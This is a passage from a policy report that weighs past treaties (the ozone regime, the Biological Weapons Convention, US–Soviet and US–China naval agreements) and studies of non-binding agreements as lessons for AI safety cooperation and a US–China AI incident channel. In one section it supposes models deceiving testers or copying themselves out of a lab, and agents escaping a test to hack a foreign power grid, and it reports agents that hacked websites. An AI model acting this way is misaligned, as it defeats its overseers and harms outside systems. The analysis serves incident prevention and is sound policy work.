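Two months after the Vienna conference, Joe Farman and two colleagues from the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that spring ozone over their research station had fallen by about a third. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the delegates did not discuss it, because scientists had not yet established its cause. They relied instead on models of worldwide ozone loss. Proof that chlorine caused the hole came around the time of the Montreal conference and had more influence on the later, deeper cuts than on the protocol signed there.

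The CFC market was unusually easy to regulate. A few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont, an American firm, made about a quarter. Spray cans could already work without CFCs. For refrigeration, companies had studied substitutes in the 1970s and thought they could produce these substitutes within several years if regulation created a market. In 1986 DuPont and an American industry group endorsed international limits because they expected restrictions at home and did not want European competitors to escape them.

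The American government was the strongest supporter among the large producers. It initially proposed eventual cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. Cost estimates help explain the American position. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the protocol's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancers, even if no other country took part (cited in law professor Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007).

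On those figures, the most important participant would have gained by acting alone. This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about undemanding treaties. But it does not explain the behaviour of China or India, because the fund and the trade measures changed the value of joining for them.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. This duty is far stricter than any in the Vienna Convention, and it doesn't depend on a country's means. But the convention has no inspectors or organisation to check compliance. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

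The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme in violation of it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

After the Cold War, the parties set out to write the missing protocol. Many delegations at a special conference in 1994 wanted a legally binding text ready by 1996, according to a United Nations working paper. The negotiators took until 2001 to produce a full draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and vaccine factories. A new organisation would have made routine visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

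In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and the whole approach behind it. American officials had two main objections. Inspectors might wrongly clear a country that was cheating, because a weapons programme can fit into a small building and use the same fermenters as a vaccine factory. Visits might also expose biodefence work and the trade secrets of American drug companies. Supporters replied that the protocol did not need to catch every cheat. They argued that declarations and visits would still make cheating harder and riskier if they forced a government to hide its work and keep its story consistent for years.

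The American refusal was enough to end the talks because they worked by consensus, but it may not have been the only obstacle. Governments still disagreed over export controls, and some that disliked the draft may have been content to let the United States take the blame. At the end of 2001 the United States also tried to cancel the negotiators' mandate. The parties spent the following years discussing national laws, laboratory security and other less contentious subjects.

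### The yearly returns

The parties already had a more modest way to reassure each other. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year about high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and related research, and in 1991 they added forms on biodefence, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) quotes the 1986 decision's firm wording, that the parties "are to implement" the exchange. In practice, however, participation is voluntary, and a government that submits nothing faces no penalty.

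For decades, most governments did not submit returns. According to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025), the parties had submitted just over 2,300 by August 2025. That is about 59 a year, or perhaps 40% of the parties in an average year. Figures in CBW Events (2024) suggest that the share passed half around 2020 and has stayed above it since. There were 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024, from about 60% of the parties. By mid-August 2025 there were 102, fourteen more than at the same point the year before.

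The recent growth is partly due to practical help. The convention's small support unit in Geneva ran 55 training events between 2022 and August 2025, and built a new website for submitting forms. The number of parties that had never sent a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. But only 63 countries, a third of the membership, sent one in each of the latest six years. The officials responsible often lack the authority to demand information from other ministries.

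Even if every party submitted a return, the returns would prove little, because nobody checks them. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the start while secretly continuing its weapons programme. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list doubts about completeness and accuracy among the main weaknesses, along with low participation, restricted access and a lack of analysis. In 2025, governments made about 65% of their returns available only to other parties, so most outside experts could not see them. The parties have made no major changes to the forms since 1991, although biology has changed greatly.

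Few of the people who could read the restricted returns do so regularly. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit asked national contact officers whether they looked at other countries' submissions. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 29% never did, 30% hardly ever, 34% sometimes and 7% regularly. The sample was small and not random, though people who travel to Geneva for such a workshop are probably more interested than most. In the same survey, 77% saw value in discussing the returns together.

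These figures suggest that counting exchanges between AI institutes can mislead. IOSCO's numbers are better evidence because a regulator requests specific records that it needs for a case. The biological returns go to everyone every April, whether or not anyone has a question. They have continued regularly through nearly 40 years of political change, but many governments seem to treat them as paperwork. Preparing a return can still be useful at home, since ministries have to find out which laboratories they are responsible for.

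### The talks in 2026

The parties returned to verification in December 2022, when they created a working group on seven subjects, including compliance, scientific advice and international assistance. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over that decision, said it broke a 21-year deadlock. The group must adopt its report by consensus and send it to the next review conference, due in 2027, or to an earlier special conference, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

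Consensus has been hard to reach even on procedure. CBW Events (2024) reports that a dispute left the parties' three-day annual meeting at the end of 2024 with only about 25 minutes of business. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, then held an extra session in February 2026 that ended with "modest progress" (CBW Events, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026).

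The August session went somewhat better. By its end, delegates had provisionally agreed on about 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates the group's progress, because a government that dislikes the final report can withdraw its consent to every paragraph, and because the remaining text contains some of the hardest disputes. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what might help a weapons programme. Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

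The group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026. The draft would set up one body for scientific advice and another for international assistance, and start a further working group on compliance and verification. Even full agreement would not give the convention inspectors. In August, some delegates privately wondered whether to move part of the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. Bencini warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding".

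### Whether to start with a framework

The international lawyer Daniel Bodansky set out the case for beginning with a framework in *The Framework Convention/Protocol Approach* (1999). Governments can start work before they agree on a remedy. Joint research narrows their disagreements about the facts, regular meetings help officials learn what others will accept, and an institution is ready to act when political support appears.

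Lawrence Susskind, a specialist in negotiation, criticised the approach in *Environmental Diplomacy* (1994) as slow and prone to producing vague texts that nobody objects to. Governments can claim credit for signing and then face less pressure to do more. A country that would never have accepted real limits can also join a framework, because it demands little, and then help to block those limits from inside.

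The ozone case supports the first view less clearly than it seems to. The Vienna Convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, so its legal duties cannot have produced the protocol. The convention also did not produce the discovery of the ozone hole, which a British team made using measurements that began in the 1950s. The negotiating process around the convention probably helped, especially the resolution that gave delegates a subject and a target date. Joint research mattered more afterwards, because the protocol required regular scientific assessments and the parties used them to justify each round of cuts.

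The biological convention gives the critics stronger support, though not on every point. A treaty with inspectors was hardly possible in 1972, since the Soviet Union rejected intrusive inspections on its territory until the late 1980s, so signing the weaker text probably did not prevent a better one. The convention also established that biological weapons were illegitimate. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, credits it with a major part in keeping such weapons from becoming widespread. Armies also found them unreliable, so it is hard to say how large that part was.

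The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also did not stop governments from agreeing on inspections for a related weapon. Its parties promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and although it took them 21 years, in 1993 they opened for signature a separate treaty with a permanent inspectorate.

The hope that exchanging information would build trust has largely proved wrong. Governments have filed returns under the biological weapons treaty for forty years without agreeing to inspections, and the early Soviet returns gave false reassurance. The worry that members would block stronger rules from inside has proved more accurate. Any of the 189 parties can veto a stronger text, even those that have never filed a return. The ozone treaty, by contrast, could begin once its members accounted for two-thirds of consumption, and they could then tighten the limits by vote.

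A different voting rule would not have saved the biological protocol, however. A majority could have adopted the draft in 2001, but the United States, home to much of the world's biotechnology industry, would have stayed out. The ozone protocol had American support, a cheap technical solution and companies that stood to profit from it.

AI shares some of these advantages, because a few companies make the most capable models, but it has no equivalent of a substitute coolant. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers, much as a fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and developers guard their trade secrets as drug companies do. These problems would make it hard to agree on limits for AI models. The agreements between AI institutes are much less demanding, because two institutes can compare test methods without any country giving up a product or admitting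 inspectors. The obstacles that stopped the biological protocol therefore would not explain a failure to cooperate on testing.

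## Naval incident agreements and the US–China AI dialogue

Nearly all the AI agreements so far are between friendly governments. But in September 2026 the United States and China, which are rivals, agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Two naval agreements give some idea of what to expect. American and Soviet officers used one from 1972 until the end of the Cold War, including during several serious crises. The United States and China made the other in 1998, and its meetings have often stopped when relations were bad.

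### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and some captains harassed the other side's ships by cutting across their paths or aiming guns at them. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet destroyers on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970.

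John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It is legally binding, though it did not need a vote in the Senate. Its main rules are practical:

- A ship watching another stays far enough away to avoid any risk of collision.
- Ships do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and do not shine searchlights at its bridge.
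- Ships keep clear of a carrier that is launching or landing aircraft.
- Pilots do not make mock attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop objects near them.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' warning of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The Soviet side wanted a minimum distance between ships, but the two navies could not agree on a figure, so the agreement only requires ships to stay "well clear" and leaves the decision to the captain. They also agreed on signals for ships to tell each other what they were about to do. In 1973 they extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

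Complaints went directly from navy to navy. If a Soviet destroyer aimed its guns at an American frigate, the frigate's captain could photograph it and report to Washington, where the US Navy would complain to the Soviet naval attaché. Soviet complaints went through the American attaché in Moscow. Once a year, a delegation of officers led by an admiral travelled to the other capital to review the incidents. The officers on both sides knew how ships handle, and they kept the meetings out of the news. The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice, so it can continue under a new president without being signed again.

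Incidents appear to have fallen a good deal. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones reported in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that potentially dangerous incidents fell from over 100 a year in the late 1960s to roughly 40 a year by the early 1980s. These are American estimates and depend on what the navy counted as dangerous. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the fall, but relations were poor again by 1983 and incidents had not returned to their old level.

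The agreement and its yearly reviews also survived political crises. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, the two fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean and mostly kept to the rules. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The main interruption came in 1985, when a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. The Pentagon cut the social events from that year's review, so the Soviet delegation refused to come, and the two sides met some months later.

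The agreement did not prevent every confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement covers only the high seas, so the two governments had to settle that dispute separately. Russia later took over the Soviet Union's part in the agreement, but in April 2016 its attack aircraft flew within about ten metres of the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, in what American officials described as a simulated attack.

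### An agreement to talk, without rules

The US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 set up a yearly meeting between the two defence ministries, with working groups and special meetings when both sides want them. Officials could discuss search and rescue, communication between ships and how to avoid accidents, but the agreement contains no rules for ships or aircraft and provides no emergency line.

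On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to him. Diplomats ended the crisis with a carefully worded American letter of regret. The two governments did not hold a special meeting under the 1998 agreement until September.

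China also stopped or skipped the meetings several times, usually for reasons that had little to do with safety at sea.

| Date | Event | Effect on the maritime talks |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | China suspends military contacts; talks resume in 2000 |
| January 2010 | The United States approves arms sales to Taiwan | China suspends military contacts; talks resume in October |
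| December 2020 | The two sides disagree about the agenda | Chinese officers do not join the video meeting; the next takes place a year later |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | China cancels the talks; a working group meets again in April 2024 |

China and the United States tried to add the missing written rules with two non-binding memoranda in November 2014. One provides for notice of major military activities, and the other contains rules of behaviour for encounters between ships. In 2015, the governments added rules for aircraft, 17 years after they had agreed to talk.

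The rules did not prevent a later increase in dangerous encounters. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China blamed American surveillance flights near its coast. The maritime talks were suspended for more than half of those two years, and during the suspension nobody reviewed encounters under the 2014 memoranda as planned.

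The two agreements had such different results partly because of the missing rules, which made a difference in 2001, but more fundamentally because the United States and China wanted different things. Legal force does not explain the difference, since both are formal international agreements. American and Soviet warships both sailed the world's oceans, so each navy wanted room to operate and could expect the other to retaliate in kind. China mainly wants American ships and aircraft to leave the waters near its coast. Detailed rules for close encounters make American surveillance safer, and China may see them as making it more acceptable. The former US Navy lawyer Pete Pedrozo argued against copying the Soviet agreement in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012), partly because China did not share the Soviet navy's interest in free use of the sea.

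Chinese leaders have also treated the meetings as a favour they can withdraw. China loses little by cancelling them, and doing so clearly shows its displeasure. In Lipson's terms, the value of continued meetings, *B*, was too low for China to keep meeting during a quarrel over Taiwan.

The talks have nevertheless always resumed. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts. Officers then met in Hawaii in April 2024 and again in Shanghai in April 2025, in the same week that President Trump announced broad new tariffs. The 1998 agreement therefore has some value, because it gives officers a meeting to return to, although that meeting has seldom been available during a crisis.

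### From Geneva to the September agreement

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry and called for the United Nations to take the main role in governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no date for another meeting.

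No second round of the dialogue followed under Biden, at least in public. In November 2024, he and Xi did agree that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement of principle included no procedure for checking compliance.

The talks resumed under Trump with different people in charge. On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held a "first dialogue" on AI during their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the delegations in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's copy of a CCTV report. "First" may mean only the first under the trade talks, but neither government presented the meeting as a continuation of the Geneva talks, which seem to have produced little that the new dialogue could use.

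Trump and Xi went further at their summit in Washington that week. They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except for some terms. The two governments' accounts differed more after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

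| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House presents as an agreed term | AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Military use | No major operation without human involvement | AI must stay under human control; no mention of military limits |
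| Wider rules | "Joint guardrails, the two of us" | The United Nations should have the main role |

The disagreement over the name is mostly harmless, but it shows that the two governments did not issue a common text. The last row is more important. On 28 September, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether it had changed its position, because the new channel looked more like the narrow American approach than the broad rules China had favoured. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report of the press conference. He did not say whether the bilateral channel would be enough.

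China has meanwhile built its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It will be an independent intergovernmental body based in the city that aims to promote international cooperation and keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Unlike a non-binding framework, an intergovernmental organisation normally has a founding treaty, a secretariat and a budget, so it has employees whose job is to keep it going. That makes it likely to last, but it doesn't guarantee useful work. The published aims are about as general as those in the AI memoranda and do not mention joint tests of models or the exchange of confidential results.

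### The exchange due by November

On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the next talks to lead to an exchange of testing methods and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange is close to what the allied institutes do in their Network, whose members have already published guidance that any government can read.

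Trump and Xi discussed AI at their meeting in Shenzhen, but it produced few public results. It lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan. Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would contain, when negotiations would start or how both countries would apply them.

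Bessent gave the most specific account of the military understanding in a television interview on 20 November. He said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this promise. It is broader than the 2024 nuclear promise but vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could satisfy it by approving a whole operation or would have to approve each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

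It is doubtful whether the separate exchange between officials took place on time. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade talks. By early December, neither government nor the press had publicly reported a meeting on that date. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. But China announced the September dialogue soon after it happened, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that the November one was delayed. By comparison, a new US–China trade board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

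Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States, and Vice-Premier He, who is responsible for the trade talks, leads it for China. No public account names CAISI or a Chinese testing institute as a participant. Bessent and He can get decisions from their presidents, which officials from a testing institute usually cannot. But a trade dispute can easily hold up cooperation on AI, as happened with the Technology Prosperity Deal. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China objected but did not cancel the meeting, which is a better result than in 2010 or 2022, though China was hosting the summit and had much to lose by cancelling it.

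EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu raised much the same questions in written comments to AFP, and added that the governments would have to define an incident. A stolen model, a break-in by an AI system and a market crash could all qualify. So far the arrangement looks much more like the 1998 agreement than the 1972 one, because it provides for contact without saying how either side should behave.

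### Incidents that only one side can see

A naval captain usually knows when a foreign destroyer has come too close. Both crews see it, and each can photograph the other's flag and hull number. Each navy also commands its own ships, so an admiral who promises to stop a dangerous manoeuvre can order his captains to stop it. These conditions made the agreements' yearly reviews useful, because officers could argue from evidence about events both sides knew had happened.

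A dangerous event in AI may happen entirely inside a company. A model could deceive its testers or try to copy itself out of a laboratory without any foreign government seeing it, and the company's own government might not know either. A channel between Washington and Beijing can carry a warning only if the company notices the problem and tells its government, and the government decides to pass it on. That decision would be difficult for Washington because the warning could reveal what an unreleased American model can do, or a weakness that Chinese intelligence could exploit. The United States was reluctant in 2026 to let even Britain test some new models early, so it is unlikely to tell China much about them.

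The 1972 agreement had a similar gap. It barely covered submerged submarines, whose value depends on the other side not knowing where they are. An American and a Russian submarine collided off northern Russia in February 1992, and another pair collided in March 1993. By then the navies had 20 years of experience with the agreement, and relations between the two governments were good. The navies could regulate encounters between ships that both sides could see, but they still kept their submarines' positions secret. AI laboratories are more like submarines than destroyers because their work is largely hidden from rivals.

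The comparison works better for incidents that cross a border. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company's network. The Chinese see the intrusion but cannot tell whether it is an accident or an attack by the US government. A quick message would help most in this case. The scenario is fairly realistic, since OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. According to the same Straits Times preview of the talks, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an event was not deliberate. He thought a hotline could be "a step in the right direction".

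In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could risk a war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. An AI version could define an incident by its effect, such as an intrusion into the other country's hospitals, power grid or military networks. The notifying country would then have to reveal little about the model itself. It might need to say only that the AI agents were not acting for the government, that the company had shut them down, and which network addresses they had used.

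Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message. A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, and an AI agent, unlike a ship, has no hull number to photograph as evidence. Through the reviews under the 1972 agreement, each navy gradually learned how honest the other was about its mistakes. An AI channel would need a similar record of small cases before anyone relied on it in a large one, which is a reason to use it for minor incidents and test it regularly. The US and China had no such practice under their 1998 agreement when their planes collided in 2001, and their meetings under it afterwards were too irregular to build much trust.

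American officials cannot warn Beijing about an escaped agent that its developer has not noticed, so better reporting at home would help with the hidden incidents. On 3 December the White House announced that six American companies had agreed to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. The companies would also announce a process for checking that models do not enter other systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is voluntary and concerns what companies know about their own models, so it includes no commitments to China.

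The understanding on military AI will be even harder to check than an incident report. Under the 1972 rules, a captain could see whether a gun was pointing at his ship. A missile looks the same whether an officer or a computer program approved the launch, and neither military will open its command systems to show which it was. Each government could still find the understanding useful as an instruction to its own forces. Testing methods are a more promising subject for cooperation, because experts could compare them on openly available models without seeing each other's secrets. The testing institutes would have to take part, but public accounts so far mention only politicians, diplomats and trade officials.

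## What studies of many agreements show

The agreements in the previous sections are among the best documented in their fields, which probably makes them unusual. If two agencies sign a memorandum and forget it, they produce no annual reports to examine. Several researchers have tried to get a more representative picture by studying large numbers of agreements, treaties or organisations.

### What American agencies promise their foreign partners

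*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), by the American law professors Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, is the study closest to the AI memoranda. The US government had no central collection of its non-binding agreements, so the professors compiled one from what agencies had put online and from 23 freedom-of-information requests. They sued three departments that were slow to answer. The collection contains more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements from 34 agencies, covering about three decades, and over 800 joint statements by leaders and ministers.

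They then searched the formal agreements for phrases typical of each kind of promise. An agreement can contain several.

| Promise | Share of formal agreements |
|---|---|
| Cooperation between regulators | 57% |
| Exchange of information | 53% |
| Future meetings or consultations | 27% |
| Confidentiality of shared information | 20% |
| Research and technical cooperation | 20% |
| Training and education | 5% |

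At least three-fifths of the agreements that promise to exchange information seem to have no confidentiality clause, although a word search can miss clauses with unusual phrasing. More of the agreements explain how to leave or end them (65%) than mention implementation (47%). Like many of these agreements, the AI memoranda leave the practical details for later.

Some agencies routinely write those details into later documents. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration told Bradley and colleagues that it often signs a general memorandum first. If it wanted to study aircraft de-icing with Canada, it would then add an annex setting up the research programme and an appendix under which each side might spend $200,000 and share the results. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said it uses non-binding texts because it often has no dedicated funding for the work and does not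 want to be bound if its budget is cut.

The database also shows that an agreement's verbs are weak evidence of whether its parties consider it binding. State Department guidance advises against "will" and "shall" in non-binding texts, but 69% of the formal agreements use "will" and 45% use "shall". In the 1990s the United States considered some defence memoranda binding that Australia, Britain and Canada considered non-binding. The difference between "will exchange" in one AI memorandum and "aim to" in another may therefore reflect only who drafted each one.

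Bradley and colleagues found that non-binding agreements had become more common, especially from the late 2000s. Part of the increase may come from better record-keeping, but nearly all the officials they interviewed also said their agencies were using such agreements more. The collection is far from complete. The Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000 documents that might qualify and had released only several hundred. The researchers also recorded what the agreements promised without checking whether the agencies did it, which is a larger limitation for the present question.

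### The American reporting law

Since 1972, the Case-Zablocki Act has required the State Department to send Congress the binding agreements that presidents make without a Senate vote. In December 2022, Congress extended the act to some non-binding agreements, starting in September 2023. The department must now send Congress their texts every month and publish most of them within 120 days after they become operative.

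According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the law covers a non-binding agreement if it could "reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy. It also covers any agreement that the chair or senior minority member of either congressional foreign affairs committee raises in writing with the Secretary of State. In April 2025 a senator used this provision to seek the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department later sent Congress the text. Agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt.

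The agency that negotiated an agreement first judges whether it is significant. Under the State Department's rule (Federal Register, 2023), one factor is whether the agreement concerns a major new initiative "rather than ongoing activities or cooperation". An opening memorandum is therefore more likely to qualify as significant than a later implementing arrangement, although the later arrangement is much better evidence that the agencies are working together.

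In *International Commitments* (2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the first 18 months. It found that the State Department had reported 311 agreements by March 2025, only 88 of them non-binding. The department had reported nearly a third of the agreements late and missed the publication deadline about half the time. It spread the published information over four web pages, with no way to search all of it by country, agency or subject.

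The UK–US memorandum on AI safety was signed about six months after the reporting law changed. If Commerce Department officials judged that it would have no significant effect on foreign policy, they had no duty to report it. A letter from one of the four senior committee members could probably still require them to report it. Publishing the text would show what the institutes promised about access to models, but the law does not require agencies to report what they have done since signing.

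### How many international organisations are inactive

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray assessed international economic organisations from 1950 onwards by their activity rather than their promises. She found that about 52% were alive and functioning, nearly 38% were "zombies" and about 10% were essentially dead. Zombies still exist but make little progress towards their goals, so they are the closest equivalent to hollow agreements. They outnumbered dead organisations by almost four to one, which fits the expectation, drawn earlier from Lipson's account, that governments would more often neglect an unwanted agreement than formally end it.

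Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats, the permanent offices that run them, could attract talented staff and make policy independently. This may be partly because talented people prefer to work at active organisations. AI memoranda between two institutes have no secretariat, so they depend on staff whose main job is something else.

The share of organisations that disappear altogether depends on the sample. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 international organisations created since 1815, of which 218, or 39%, had ceased to exist. In *What Kills International Organizations?* she names outside shocks as a leading cause. Her figure is much higher than Gray's 10%, but her sample covers two centuries, two world wars and organisations of every kind.

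Gray acknowledges that her categories do not easily fit an organisation that has stopped its original work and found something else to do. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, she uses four categories: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. She recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. By that standard, the Network of AI institutes has changed more than it has stagnated. Its members kept meeting but wrote guidance instead of running joint tests, a change that a count of meetings alone would not show.

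Based on Gray's results alone, a reasonable starting guess is that an AI agreement has roughly even odds of being active. The true odds might be lower because AI agreements lack a secretariat and a budget, or higher because two institutes comparing test methods have a much easier task than a dozen governments trying to merge their economies. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

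An active agreement can still achieve nothing. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed existing research on whether treaties do what governments intended. One of them wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the project took ten years and that they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 quantitative studies and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

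Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms, such as penalties for breaking the rules, seemed likely to improve results in those weaker fields. Poirier and Hoffman therefore recommend enforcement to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

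The Montreal Protocol fits this pattern, because it was an unusually successful environmental treaty and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. But governments choose which penalties to accept, and they may accept them mainly where they already expect to obey. Studies would then credit the penalties with good behaviour that would have happened anyway. Countries' interests may also have already been fairly close in trade and finance, a condition Verdier thought networks of regulators needed.

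The results are hard to apply to AI institutes for two further reasons. First, Hoffman and colleagues studied treaties, so even the good results in finance do not directly cover IOSCO's non-binding memorandum. Second, they measured final outcomes, such as less pollution or fewer human rights abuses. By that measure, a pollution treaty whose members exchanged data every week for 20 years would be a failure if the air got no cleaner. It is still unclear whether the AI agreements lead to exchanges of information, and whether those exchanges make AI safer is a separate question.

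### Why signatories may cooperate more even if an agreement does nothing

Governments choose which agreements to sign, so comparing signatories with non-signatories creates a selection problem. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this problem central to their 1996 article on undemanding treaties. They described an agreement as deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deeper agreements offer larger gains but also a larger temptation to cheat, so Downs and his colleagues argued that these agreements need stronger enforcement.

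Suppose there are 100 pairs of technical agencies. In 50 of them, the staff know each other well, and these close pairs each exchange 20 test results a year whether or not they have signed a memorandum. The other 50 are distant pairs, which each exchange five a year with or without a memorandum. Close pairs are much more likely to sign one.

| | Signed a memorandum | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Close pairs | 40 pairs, 20 exchanges each | 10 pairs, 20 exchanges each |
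| Distant pairs | 10 pairs, 5 exchanges each | 40 pairs, 5 exchanges each |
| Average per pair | 17 exchanges | 8 exchanges |

The 50 pairs that signed average (40 × 20 + 10 × 5) ÷ 50 = 17 exchanges, and the 50 that did not average (10 × 20 + 40 × 5) ÷ 50 = 8. The signatories exchange more than twice as many results, although signing changed nothing. In general,

observed gap = effect of the agreement + gap that would have existed anyway.

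In this example, signing has no effect, and the whole observed gap of 9 comes from which pairs chose to sign. A researcher who knew which pairs were close could compare signers with equally close non-signers and would find no difference. That information is hard to get for real agencies because nobody records which testers used to share an office.

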